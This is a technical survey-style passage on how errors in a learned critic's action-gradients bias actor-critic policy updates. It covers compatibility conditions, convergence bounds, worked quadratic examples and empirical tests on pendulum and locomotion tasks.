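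The bound depends on the error in the critic's slope at the actions the policy chooses, not on the error in its value. The critic could be very wrong at every other action without affecting this update, but the next update may move the policy to one of those actions.

The bound can also be very loose, because it adds up the sizes of the errors and ignores their directions. If the critic's slope is too steep in half of the states and too shallow in the other half, the errors may cancel in the parameters those states share. The same proof works for a reparameterised stochastic policy, with an extra average over the noise. The bound is very loose for the ripple in that case, because the average size of the slope error is 6.4 while the bias is zero.

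A different guarantee depends on values instead. Chen (2026), in *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considers SAC, whose values include the entropy bonus. Suppose the critic's value error is at most $\epsilon_Q$ for every state and action, and the new policy scores at least as well as the old one on the critic in every state, give or take $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$. Then the new policy's true value in any state falls by at most

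$$\frac{2\epsilon_Q + \epsilon_{\text{opt}}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\epsilon_Q = 0.01$, $\epsilon_{\text{opt}} = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 2. This is consistent with the ripple example because the bound only rules out the policy getting much worse. A policy stuck on one of the ripple's small peaks meets the condition exactly because it doesn't change. For the critic that is 100 too high everywhere, the bound allows a loss of 20,000 even though the actor's update is exact. Value error and action-gradient error are therefore not interchangeable, since the first limits how much harm an update can do and the second limits how far the update departs from the right direction.

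### Compatible function approximation

A critic doesn't have to be accurate to give an unbiased gradient. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, found two conditions under which a wrong critic still gives the right answer, and called such critics compatible with the policy. Tomczak, Munoz de Cote and colleagues (2019), in *Compatible features for Monotonic Policy Improvement*, restate them as follows for a critic $f_w(s,a)$ and a stochastic policy:

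1. The critic's derivative with respect to its own weights equals the score, $\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. This makes the critic linear in $w$, with one weight for each policy parameter, plus an optional term that depends only on the state.
2. The weights minimise the mean squared error between $f_w$ and $Q^\pi$, over the states and actions of the current policy.

At the minimum of a squared error, the remaining error is uncorrelated with everything the weights could have adjusted:

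$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q^\pi - f_w)\,\nabla_w f_w\big] = 0$$

The condition on the critic's form makes $\nabla_w f_w$ equal to the score, so the equation becomes $\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[f_w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, and the critic gives the exact policy gradient. The critic may be badly wrong, but its error multiplied by the score averages to zero.

With one torque and an adjustable mean, the score is proportional to $a - \mu$, so the compatible critic is a straight line. For $Q(a) = -(a-1)^2$, $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the best-fitting line is $-1.01 + 2a$. Its slope is exactly the true gradient, 2, even though the line fits the parabola poorly. At the best torque, $a = 1$, it predicts 0.99 where the true value is 0, and it keeps rising beyond that point while $Q$ falls.

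Silver and colleagues proved the counterpart for deterministic policies. The critic's slope at the policy's action must equal the actor's Jacobian multiplied by a weight vector $w$, and $w$ must minimise the mean squared error of the slope rather than of the value. A critic of the right form is

$$Q_w(s,a) = \big(a - \mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)^{\!\top} w + V_v(s)$$

where $V_v$ can be any function of the state. Here too the slope may be wrong in individual states, so long as the errors cancel once the Jacobian has converted them into parameter changes. Silver and colleagues concede that such a critic is useless for predicting the values of distant actions, but a local critic is enough to tell the actor which way to move.

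The condition on the fit is harder to meet because it requires a regression on the true action-gradients, and nobody has unbiased samples of those. Silver and colleagues instead trained their critic with ordinary Q-learning, reasoning that if the functions are smooth, a critic that fits the values well should also have approximately correct action-gradients. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* calls such smoothness assumptions "hazy".

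Deep critics also violate the condition on form. A compatible critic needs one weight for every parameter of the actor, and its features change whenever the actor does. Balduzzi and Ghifary found that when the actor is a neural network, the critic needs the input to every unit in the actor and that unit's influence on the output, and ordinary backpropagation is not enough to train it. DDPG, TD3 and SAC use a separate network with its own features, trained for a few steps at a time on old data, so their critics satisfy neither condition. Saglam and Kalogerias call the modern successors of the deterministic method "technically unsound" on these grounds. The criticism is fair as far as guarantees go, but a critic can fail both conditions and still have a small action-gradient error.

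Score-function methods have the same problem when they use a parametric critic for the value of an action. Tomczak and colleagues extended the theory to the surrogate objective of TRPO and PPO, where the data come from a slightly older policy. Compatible features for this objective include the score multiplied by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, and the score alone if the regression weights each sample by that ratio. They argue that methods that optimise this objective with other critics have a bias that had gone unnoticed.

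### Fitting a critic to noisy returns

Silver and colleagues mention that if a stochastic policy's critic meets both compatibility conditions, the algorithm is equivalent to one with no critic, citing earlier work by Sutton and others.

To see why, let the agent try $n$ torques $a_i = \mu + \sigma\epsilon_i$ in the same state and record the returns $R_i$. It then fits a line $f(a) = c + b(a-\mu)$ by least squares. The fit leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with $a_i - \mu$ in the sample, so

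$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i\,\frac{a_i-\mu}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(a_i)\,\frac{a_i-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side is the REINFORCE estimate from the raw returns, and the right side is the same formula with the critic's predictions in place of the returns. The two estimates are equal, including their noise.

A pathwise method would use the line's slope $b$. This is almost the same quantity again: it equals the score-function estimate with the average return as its baseline, multiplied by the ratio of $\sigma^2$ to the variance of the torques actually sampled. If the returns have noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the standard error of the slope is

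$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 1. The score-function estimate with an exact baseline has a standard error of 1.04 in the quadratic example. After a hundred runs, either method gives a slope of 2, plus or minus about 1.

However, the methods look very different from the actor's side. The slope of a line is the same everywhere, so every pathwise sample gives the same gradient, and the measured variance of the actor's gradient is zero. The sampling noise is now in the fitted critic, where it looks like bias. Strictly speaking, it is still variance, because the errors would average out over many repetitions of the whole experiment, each with a newly fitted critic. But a single training run has only one critic at a time, and all the actor's updates share its error until the critic changes substantially.

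Suppose the actor makes 100 small updates, each moving the mean by 0.001 times the estimated slope. With the true slope near 2, the mean should move by about 0.2. With one fixed critic, the errors all point the same way and typically add up to 0.1. With a fresh batch of 100 runs for every update, the errors partly cancel and come to about 0.01, but this takes 10,000 runs instead of 100. A single line fitted to all 10,000 runs would have a slope error of 0.1 and would also put the mean off by about 0.01, so for a given amount of data the critic neither adds nor removes noise.

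Any real advantage must come from information that the plain score-function estimate doesn't use. A critic can pool data from similar states, earlier policies and more distant actions. If the recorded torques have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the slope's standard error falls from 1 to about 0.1. But this works only if the critic has the right shape. Suppose the wider data centre on a torque of −0.5 because an earlier policy gathered them. A straight line fitted to the parabola then has a slope of 3, but the correct slope at the current mean is 2. More data won't fix this error. A quadratic critic would give the correct slope. A neural critic falls somewhere in between, because it can fit a curve but the curve's shape has to be estimated from noisy data.

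Grudic and Ungar showed in *Rates of Convergence of Performance Gradient Estimates Using Function Approximation and Bias* that a linear critic can make gradient estimates converge more slowly, and so need more data, than using no critic at all. The slowdown depends on the number of actions and of basis functions in the critic.

### Bootstrapped targets, old states and missing discounts

Most deep critics use TD learning rather than complete returns. TD learning builds each target from the critic's own estimate of the next value, which is called bootstrapping. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) describes the usual tradeoff, in which the critic's errors carry over into the target but the target varies less than a full return, because a full return depends on a long series of random actions, transitions and rewards. Targets that include several observed rewards before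 the estimate have intermediate bias and variance.

The inherited error biases the slope only if it changes with the action. If the critic overestimates every next state by 10, the target is 9.9 too high at every torque, and its slope is unaffected. Suppose instead that the overestimate grows by 0.5 for each unit of joint speed, and each extra newton-metre of torque adds 0.2 units of speed. The target's slope is then too high by $0.99 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \approx 0.1$ per newton-metre. Even a critic that fits its targets perfectly learns this false slope.

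Replayed data would bias the update even if the critic were perfect, because the buffer's mix of states differs from the current policy's. Suppose the gradient for one policy parameter is +1 in state A and −1 in state B, and the current policy spends 80% of its time in A and the rest in B. The correct average gradient is +0.6, but a buffer with equal numbers of both states gives zero. The mismatch matters less if the actor is flexible enough to choose the best action in each state separately.

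Silver and colleagues handle replayed states by changing the objective to the policy's value averaged over the states in the data. The exact gradient of this objective includes a term for how the Q-function itself changes with the policy, which they drop. They justify this with an argument that Degris and colleagues had made for stochastic policies, that the simpler update can keep the same local optima.

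Practical algorithms also tend to ignore the discount when they average over states. In the theorem, a state visited at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 5% at step 300. Drawing uniformly from a buffer gives step 300 the same weight as the first step. Most PPO implementations also weight steps equally, so this departure from the true gradient is not specific to pathwise estimation. Equal weighting is often what the engineer wants, since few people building a walking robot care twenty times more about its first step than its three-hundredth.

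### The critic's residual as a reward

Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, derived an exact expression for the error that the critic introduces. It uses the critic's *residual*, the amount by which its value falls short of a one-step look-ahead:

$$\delta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_w(s',a')\big] - Q_w(s,a)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. The true Q-function satisfies the same equation with a residual of zero. Subtracting the two equations gives

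$$Q^\pi(s,a) - Q_w(s,a) = \delta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a') - Q_w(s',a')\big]$$

The value error therefore follows the same recursion as a Q-function, with the residual in place of the reward. So the gap between the true policy gradient and the critic's version is also a policy gradient, for an imaginary task in which the agent collects residuals instead of rewards and the residuals are held fixed during differentiation. Wen and colleagues prove this for the general policy-gradient formula with a critic, and it also holds for pathwise updates because they have the same average.

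The result agrees with the simple cases. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a residual of $99 - 100 = -1$ at every step. In a task that never ends, every policy collects the same total from a constant reward, so the policy gradient for that reward is zero and so is the bias. The result also explains how a critic with a small TD error can still give a biased gradient. A residual of 0.01 at every step adds up to a value error of 1. If the policy can steer towards states with larger or smaller residuals, the accumulated error varies with the policy's actions, which can bias the gradient.

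Wen and colleagues also analysed a second actor update, which maximises the critic's value only at the states where runs begin. Its gap is larger because it leaves out the policy's direct effect on all later actions.

To close the gap, they trained a second critic on the residuals and added its gradient to the actor's. This correction pushes the actor toward regions where the first critic underestimates the return and away from regions where it overestimates it. In a small grid world with a tabular critic, the corrected method reached about the same final return as the standard one in over 150,000 fewer steps, and the sum of the two critics tracked the true return better than the first critic alone.

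They then added the correction to SAC and tested it on a pendulum, a reaching arm and the two-legged "half-cheetah". The corrected version learned faster than plain SAC on all three tasks and ended with a higher return on the reaching arm. It also beat a version of SAC with ten critic updates for each actor update, which was itself consistently better than SAC with the usual one. That comparison matters because training the first critic harder is a simpler alternative to training a second one to predict its errors. Still, the evidence is thin, with five runs on each of three fairly easy tasks. The method also needed a limit on the size of the residuals, since large ones made the second critic unstable. The second critic is also learned, so its own errors bias the correction.

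Their other remedy was to make the actor's gradient account for how the critic would change as the policy changes. They proved that this gives the exact policy gradient when the critic stores a separate value for every state-action pair and weights its errors by how often the current policy visits each pair. With neural networks, the method did no better than plain SAC. The proof requires differentiating the distribution of visited states, which cannot be done from a batch of recorded samples.

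## Why does an incorrect critic lead to a stable but wrong policy?

Random errors in the gradient point in different directions from one update to the next, so they largely cancel over many updates. A bias can keep pushing the policy in the same direction. If the critic stays fixed, the policy keeps moving until it reaches a maximum of the critic's own value estimate, and then stays there.

### Where the updates stop

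Take a single state and keep the critic's weights fixed. Each pathwise update is then a noisy gradient step on

$$\hat J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_w(a)\big],$$

the critic's average value under the policy. As an estimate of the gradient of $\hat J$, the pathwise estimate has no bias at all, so the ordinary theory of stochastic gradient ascent applies. With suitable step sizes, the policy climbs to a local maximum of $\hat J$ and stays near it. The true Q-function appears nowhere in the update, so it has no influence on where the policy stops. In a task with many states, the same thing happens in each state, provided the actor is flexible enough to set each state's action separately.

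The gradient of $\hat J$ equals the true gradient plus the bias $b$, so the true gradient is $-b$ wherever the gradient of $\hat J$ is zero. The policy stops at such a point even though the true return could still improve, at a rate equal to the size of the bias there.

In the quadratic example, the true function is $-(a-1)^2$. Suppose the critic has instead learned $-(a-0.4)^2$, which has the right shape but the wrong peak. The policy has $\sigma = 0.1$, and each update uses one sampled torque and a step size of 0.05. The critic's slope at the sampled torque is $-2(a-0.4)$, so the mean moves as follows:

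$$\mu_{t+1} - 0.4 = 0.9\,(\mu_t - 0.4) - 0.01\,\epsilon_t$$

Each update moves the mean a tenth of the way to 0.4 and adds a little noise. Starting from 0, the mean reaches about 0.26 after ten updates and 0.39 after forty. It then fluctuates around 0.4 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0001/0.19} \approx 0.023$. The expected return at 0.4 is 0.36 below the return at the best torque.

A score-function learner that uses the true returns, with $Q(\mu)$ as its baseline, behaves differently. With $d = \mu - 1$ and the same step size, its update is

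$$d_{t+1} = (1 - 0.1\,\epsilon_t^2)\,d_t - 0.005\,\epsilon_t^3$$

On average this also removes a tenth of the remaining distance, but towards the true optimum. The mean settles around 1 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.000375/0.17} \approx 0.047$. It scatters twice as much as the pathwise learner's mean, but this lowers the return by only about 0.002.

Larger batches and smaller steps reduce the scatter of both learners without moving the centre of either:

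| Setting | Pathwise, wrong critic | Score function, true returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample per update, step size 0.05 | 0.400 ± 0.023 | 1.000 ± 0.047 |
| 100 samples per update, step size 0.05 | 0.400 ± 0.002 | 1.000 ± 0.004 |
| 1 sample per update, step size 0.005 | 0.400 ± 0.007 | 1.000 ± 0.014 |

If the policy also learns its standard deviation $\sigma$, the critic's gradient for $\sigma$ is $-2\sigma$, so the noise shrinks towards zero and the policy settles at 0.4.

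Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2019), in *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods*, measured this kind of floor with a neural critic. They used a score-function estimator that averages the critic's values over many sampled actions in each state, so it has the same bias as a pathwise estimator with the same critic. On a pole-balancing task, they trained the networks for 1,000 episodes and estimated the true gradient from another 1,000 runs. They computed the mean squared error of the critic-based estimate with between 1 and 512 sampled actions per state. The error fell towards a positive value instead of zero, and the part above that value shrank in proportion to one over the number of actions. Petit and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the critic. Some of it may come from differences between states, which sampling more actions in the same state cannot average out either.

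A given slope error in the critic lowers the return more when the true function is flatter. If the true function is quadratic with curvature $c$, a constant slope error $b$ moves the stopping point by $b/c$ and lowers the return by $b^2/(2c)$. Here the critic's slope is 1.2 too low everywhere and $c = 2$, which gives the shift of 0.6 and the loss of 0.36. If $c$ were 0.2, the same slope error would move the policy by 6 and lower the return by 3.6.

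### Early help and late harm

The wrong critic gives the right direction when the mean is below 0.4 or above 1, but between those values it pushes the policy away from the optimum. This is an example of what Silver and colleagues warned about, that a critic's gradient may not be an ascent direction. A policy that starts at 0.9 loses only 0.01, but the critic then moves it down to 0.4, where it loses 0.36.

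The pathwise estimate through the wrong critic also gets worse relative to the score-function estimate as the policy improves. The mean squared error of a gradient estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. With $n$ samples, the pathwise estimate has an error of $1.44 + 0.04/n$ everywhere. The score-function estimate has no bias, and its error is $(8d^2 + 0.15)/n$, which falls as the policy approaches the true optimum. The last column below shows how many samples each estimate must use for the score-function estimate to have the lower error.

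| Mean $\mu$ | True gradient | Critic's gradient | Score-function variance, one sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 8.15 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.03 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.15 | 1 |

At $\mu = 0$, five samples give errors of 1.63 for the score function and 1.45 for the wrong critic. With six samples, the score function's error drops to 1.36 while the critic's hardly changes. These figures assume noiseless returns. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would raise the score-function variance by 100, and the first row would then need 76 samples.

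A gradient estimate with lower mean squared error can still lead to slower learning. With a step size of 0.05 and one sample at $\mu = 0$, the score-function update raises the expected return by 0.170, while the critic's update raises it by only 0.078, even though the score-function estimate has more than five times the mean squared error. When steps are small, the noise averages out over many updates, so the average direction matters more. The critic's update is better only when the step size is above about 0.21.

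The wrong critic's early advantage comes from larger steps. With a step size of 0.5, one pathwise update moves the mean from 0 to about 0.4, give or take 0.1, and cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.37. The score-function learner becomes unstable if its step size exceeds a third. With a step size of a sixth, it needs three updates to get below 0.37, and it keeps improving after that. If the returns had noise with a standard deviation of 1, it would need about 45 updates, even with the best step size for each one, so the wrong critic's advantage lasts longer when returns are noisier.

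### When bias speeds learning up

The effect of bias on a single update depends on whether it points the same way as the true gradient. If the true gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of parameter change, then an update with step size $\eta$, bias $b$ and noise variance $v$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_{t+1})\big] \;\ge\; J(\theta_t) + \eta\big(\|\nabla J\|^2 + \nabla J\cdot b\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}L\eta^2\big(\|\nabla J + b\|^2 + v\big)$$

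For small steps, the middle term dominates. The bias speeds up improvement when the dot product $\nabla J\cdot b$ is positive, and slows or reverses it when the dot product is negative. Petit and colleagues draw this conclusion from a related theorem for smooth, concave objectives. They add that the expected return still rises at every update if the bias stays small compared with the true gradient. But the true gradient shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum, so a bias that doesn't shrink with it must eventually become too large relative to it.

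If the quadratic example starts from the other side, at $\mu = 2$, the critic's bias helps at first and then hurts. The true gradient there is −2 and the critic's is −3.2, so the policy moves faster in the right direction. After nine updates with the wrong critic, the mean is on average at 1.02 and the loss is almost zero, while a pathwise learner with the true slope has reached 1.39, with a loss of 0.15. But the critic's slope at 1 is −1.2, so the policy continues past the best torque towards 0.4. The learner with the true slope has the lower loss from the fourteenth update onwards.

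The true return during this run rises quickly, peaks and then declines to a steady lower level. Keeping the best policy seen so far would preserve the peak return, but identifying that policy requires enough test runs. In a run that starts at 0, keeping the best policy would gain almost nothing, because the policy never gets much beyond 0.4.

Bias can also speed up learning without harming the final policy if the critic peaks at the right action. The critic $-3(a-1)^2$ is three times too steep, which triples the speed of learning with small steps, but a larger step size would do the same. With several action dimensions, a wrong critic can also compensate for differences in curvature between them, which a single step size cannot do. Suppose the true slope changes by 100 per unit of one torque and by 1 per unit of another. The step size must be below 0.02 to keep the first torque stable, so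 the second moves less than 2% of the remaining distance to its optimum per update. A critic that exaggerates the second slope a hundredfold lets both torques approach their optima at the same rate.

### What convergence theorems guarantee

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analysed gradient steps that contain the true gradient, zero-mean noise and a bias. They let part of the bias grow with the true gradient and limit the rest by a constant:

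$$\|b\|^2 \;\le\; m\,\|\nabla J\|^2 + \zeta^2, \qquad 0 \le m < 1$$

For a smooth objective and a small enough step size $\eta$, the squared true gradient, averaged over $T$ updates, is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1-m}\left[\frac{2F_0}{\eta T} + \eta L v + \zeta^2\right]$$

where $F_0$ is the initial gap to the best possible performance. More updates reduce the first term, and smaller steps or larger batches reduce the second. Neither affects $\zeta^2$. Ajalloeian and Stich also give an example that reaches this floor exactly, so no better general bound is possible under the same assumptions.

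They prove a stronger result for objectives where a large performance gap always comes with a large gradient, so that $\|\nabla J\|^2 \ge 2c\,(J^* - J)$ for some constant $c$, where $J^*$ is the best performance. The initial gap then shrinks exponentially, and the gap that remains is at most

$$\frac{\zeta^2 + \eta L v}{2c\,(1-m)}$$

The quadratic example has $c = L = 2$, $\zeta = 1.2$, $m = 0$, $v = 0.04$ and $\eta = 0.05$, so the bound is 0.361. The actual loss is 0.3605.

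The two parts of the bias affect learning very differently. If $\zeta = 0$, the learner reaches the same solutions as an unbiased one, only more slowly. For example, the critic $-0.1(a-1)^2$ has slopes ten times too shallow ($m = 0.81$), but it still leads to a torque of 1. At a step size of 0.05, each update removes 1% of the remaining distance instead of 10%.

The steep critic $-3(a-1)^2$ violates the condition because its bias is twice as large as the true gradient. But its gradient always points in the right direction, and *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) covers such cases. Its results require only that the dot product of the average estimate and the true gradient is at least $\|\nabla J\|^2$. The final policy depends on whether the critic's slope is zero at the same actions as the true slope, and much less on the size of the critic's slope elsewhere.

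A policy can be bad even when its true gradient is small. In an example adapted from Ajalloeian and Stich, the reward has a rounded peak at the best action and falls by 1 for each unit of distance from it. If the estimated slope is wrong by a constant 2, it points away from the peak on one side, and a learner that starts there keeps moving away. The true squared gradient never exceeds 1, which is within the bound of 4, but the return falls without limit. If the action were the torque of a real motor, which has a maximum, the policy would drift to that maximum and stay there.

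Most deep reinforcement learning uses optimisers that adapt the step size to past gradients, but these don't remove the floor either. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) covers such optimisers, including Adagrad and RMSProp, and describes an experiment that adds an artificial bias to every gradient. A constant bias left a permanent error, but a bias that shrank as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of updates, did not slow convergence. A critic that improves during training could therefore be harmless in the end, if its slopes become accurate where the policy uses them.

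### Convergence of actor-critic methods

In theorems about actor-critic algorithms, the critic's error biases the policy gradient. *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* (2023) proves convergence, for any size of critic error, to the neighbourhood of a stationary point (a point where the true gradient is zero). In this analysis, part of the bias comes from training the critic for too few steps, and more steps reduce it. The rest comes from the limited range of functions the critic can represent, and only a more flexible critic reduces it.

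Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation*, extended such results to deep networks with continuous states and actions. They bound the average squared policy gradient after $T$ updates by

$$O\!\left(\frac{\log^2 T}{\sqrt{T}}\right) + O(\epsilon_{\text{app}})$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ limits the root-mean-square value error of the best critic that the network could represent for any policy. The first term vanishes with training but the second remains. On a pendulum, they measured a decline proportional to $T^{-0.51}$, close to the predicted $T^{-0.5}$.

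In a comparison of critics on six simulated bodies, the linear critic, which can represent the smallest range of functions, had the lowest final reward on all six. On the half-cheetah it scored 299, while a network with 256 units per layer scored 2,250. A wider network with 512 units scored 1,692, so being able to represent the value function better doesn't guarantee a better policy.

This theorem doesn't directly cover the pathwise methods. Its actor uses the score function, weighted by the critic's one-step prediction error, and $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ measures errors in value instead of slope.

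Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deterministic policy gradient*, gave the first convergence rate for deterministic policy gradient methods. With either on-policy or off-policy data, reaching a stationary policy to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to $\epsilon^{-2}$. *Off-Policy Average Reward Actor-Critic with Deterministic Policy Search* (2023) gives a rate of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ for an on-policy method that maximises the average reward per step instead of the discounted sum. The assumptions behind such results are hard to meet with deterministic policies. The guarantees also apply to the size of the gradient, not the return, so the policy may still end at a poor local maximum or a saddle point, where the return rises in some directions and falls in others.

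Mu and Klabjan (2024) proved in *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* that an actor-critic method with biased gradients can escape saddle points if the bias is small enough. This takes many steps, with about $\epsilon^{-6.5}$ actor updates and $\epsilon^{-8}$ steps of critic training between updates. Their argument builds on earlier proofs in which random noise in the updates pushes the parameters off the saddle. Low-variance gradients have less of this noise, so the parameters may stay near a saddle point for longer.

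*On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro, 2019) compares three ways of training a linear critic on a task of navigating around an obstacle. Accelerated gradient TD converged fastest but led to a worse stationary point than ordinary TD and plain gradient TD did. The result comes from a single navigation problem with a score-function actor, but it is an example outside the quadratic where the fastest convergence did not produce the best policy.

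### An experiment on a two-dimensional function

Voelcker and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small experiment in their REPPO paper. The learner adjusts the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over two variables to maximise the average value of a function of those variables. The experiment has no states, rewards over time or critic training.

They used the six-hump camel function, a standard test for optimisation methods:

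$$f(x,y) = \left(4 - 2.1x^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x^4\right)x^2 + xy + \left(4y^2 - 4\right)y^2$$

Researchers usually minimise this function. When flipped for maximisation, it has six peaks, two of which tie for the highest. Voelcker and colleagues started all runs close to the global optimum because they wanted to compare how smoothly the methods converged, and any gradient method can get trapped on a lower peak.

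In their main comparison, Voelcker and colleagues tested four learners. One used the score function with the true function's values, and another used the pathwise gradient with the true function's slopes. The other two used pathwise gradients through surrogates, small neural networks with three layers of 16 units. The researchers fitted the inaccurate surrogate to 32 points and the accurate one to 1,024. Each learner drew five samples from its current Gaussian at every update.

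Such a network has several hundred weights, far more than the 32 values it was fitted to. The data therefore left the slopes between the points largely undetermined, and those slopes depended instead on the network's tendency towards smooth functions. Near the global optimum, the camel function's slope changes by about 8 per unit of $x$ and 16 per unit of $y$, so a constant slope error of 1 in the $x$ direction would move the stopping point by roughly 0.13.

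All three pathwise learners followed much smoother paths than the score-function learner. The learners with the true gradients and the accurate surrogate both did well. The learner with the inaccurate surrogate was just as steady, but Voelcker and colleagues conclude in the July 2025 version of their paper that an incorrect surrogate makes the learner converge to a wrong solution. They therefore aim for a value function that gives a low-variance direction "without converging to a suboptimal solution".

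In a second comparison, Voelcker and colleagues tested the effect of reusing samples. For each method, they plotted 100 paths of eight updates starting from the middle of a run. The plain score-function and pathwise learners drew new samples at every update. Two other score-function learners drew one set of samples at the start and used importance sampling to correct for the changing policy, one with PPO's clipping and one without. Importance sampling made the variance much worse. Clipping prevented the most extreme failures but didn't reduce the variance by much.

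The experiment supports the fixed-critic argument, but it is weaker as a comparison between pathwise and score-function methods. Voelcker and colleagues tried several step sizes, and their main plot shows the score-function learner at one chosen to let the true pathwise gradient learn reliably. They acknowledge that the score-function learner converged more reliably with smaller steps, though this took considerably more computation. Subtracting a running average of the values as a baseline also reduced its variance significantly, but larger steps or fewer samples could still easily destabilise it, which is a real disadvantage.

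The learners also had different amounts of information. The accurate surrogate was built from 1,024 values of the function, as many as the score-function learner uses in about 205 updates. Exact values like these are not available in reinforcement learning.

The surrogates also stayed fixed. A real critic keeps learning from the actions the policy takes, which may correct a false peak once the policy reaches it. The experiment used only one function, with one surrogate of each quality, and another set of 32 points could have produced a surrogate whose peak was closer to the true one or further away. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary neural network can lead steadily to a wrong answer, but not how often this happens or how much it reduces return in a real task.

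### Why agreement between runs proves little

Researchers usually train an algorithm several times with different random seeds and report the average result and the spread. The spread helps readers judge whether a result is repeatable, but it doesn't measure an error that all the runs share.

Over 20 runs of the quadratic example with the wrong critic, the final torques would average about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.023. The 95% confidence interval for the average would run from 0.39 to 0.41, far from the best torque of 1. Twenty score-function runs on true returns would have twice the spread, but their average would be close to 1. Comparing the two methods only by their consistency across runs would therefore favour the wrong one.

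In practice each run trains its own critic, so the critics differ. If their peaks averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the final torques would spread by about 0.1. That spread measures how much the critics' errors vary between runs, but not their shared error of 0.6, which could come from a network that is too smooth, TD targets with a false slope, or the same gaps in the data.

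A learning curve that levels off is ambiguous in the same way. The policy at 0.4 has stopped improving, the actor's average gradient is zero, and the critic's estimate is at its maximum. All three would also be true at the real optimum with a correct critic.

Comparing the critic's predictions with actual returns reveals some errors but doesn't show whether the critic's slopes are correct. At a torque of 0.4, the critic predicts an average value of −0.01, but the actual average is −0.37. A critic that was 0.36 too high everywhere would have the same gap at the best torque, even though its slopes were correct.

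A more direct test is to change the policy's action slightly and measure the true return. Moving the mean from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the expected return by 0.24, a slope of 1.2, while the critic's slope is zero. If the returns had noise with a standard deviation of 1, estimating this slope with a standard error of 0.3 would take about 560 runs at each of the two torques. With many states and action dimensions, the test needs far more runs, and the reason for using a critic is to avoid them.

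## How accurate are the action-gradients of trained critics?

Only a few researchers have compared a trained critic's action-gradients with the true ones. They either differentiate a simulator or run many trials with slightly different actions, which is rarely practical outside simulation. The two main tests date from 2020 and 2021, and both found that the critics' gradients were inaccurate. Work from 2026 adds evidence on how well critics rank actions and how much gradient errors affect the final policy.

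### A pendulum with a known gradient

*How to Learn a Useful Critic?* reports a test on a pendulum controlled by a single torque, where a differentiable simulator supplied exact derivatives. The actor had fixed random weights, so the true Q-function did not change while the critic trained. At each step of a run, the test compared the critic's action-gradient with the derivative of the discounted sum of the remaining rewards with respect to the torque.

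Over four runs, the critic trained by ordinary TD learning failed completely to predict the action-gradient. The paper's method, MAGE, trained an otherwise identical critic on action-gradients as well as values, and that critic became steadily more accurate. The network could therefore represent the right action-gradients, but ordinary TD learning didn't produce them.

The choice of training data may explain much of this failure. In the published algorithm, both critics train at the torque that the current actor would choose, not the one stored in the buffer. With a fixed actor, each state is therefore paired with only one torque. A critic could fit such data perfectly by predicting a value from the state alone, and its slope with respect to torque would then be zero everywhere. In normal training the actor keeps changing, and standard TD3 also trains on the noisy actions in its buffer, so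 the data contain some information about slopes. The test shows that a small TD error doesn't guarantee a correct slope, but the slope error is probably smaller in a working agent than in this test.

### Four simulated bodies

Keynan, Sarafian and Kraus (2021), in *Recomposing the Reinforcement Learning Building Blocks with Hypernetworks*, tested the critics of TD3 agents that were learning to control a hopper, a walker, a half-cheetah and an ant. Every 10,000 training steps, they picked 15 states and ran 15 trials from each, adding Gaussian noise of scale 0.3 to the first action and following the policy afterwards. They then fitted a linear function of the first action to each state's 15 returns and used its slope as the true action-gradient.

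They compared only the directions of the gradients, because TD learning can get the scale of the values wrong. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The average similarity over states and tasks was "very low" throughout training. The paper gives the values only in plots.

The result depended on the critic's architecture. A standard critic feeds the state and action into one network. With the usual piecewise-linear units, any two inputs that activate the same units have exactly the same slope. Keynan and colleagues also tried a hypernetwork, in which one network takes the state and outputs the weights of a second, smaller network that takes the action. This lets the slope vary more freely from state to state. The hypernetwork had the highest average similarity, especially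 in the first 100,000 steps, and was the only one of the three designs whose average stayed above zero throughout. The third design reversed the roles of state and action, and its agents generally received less reward than those with the standard critic.

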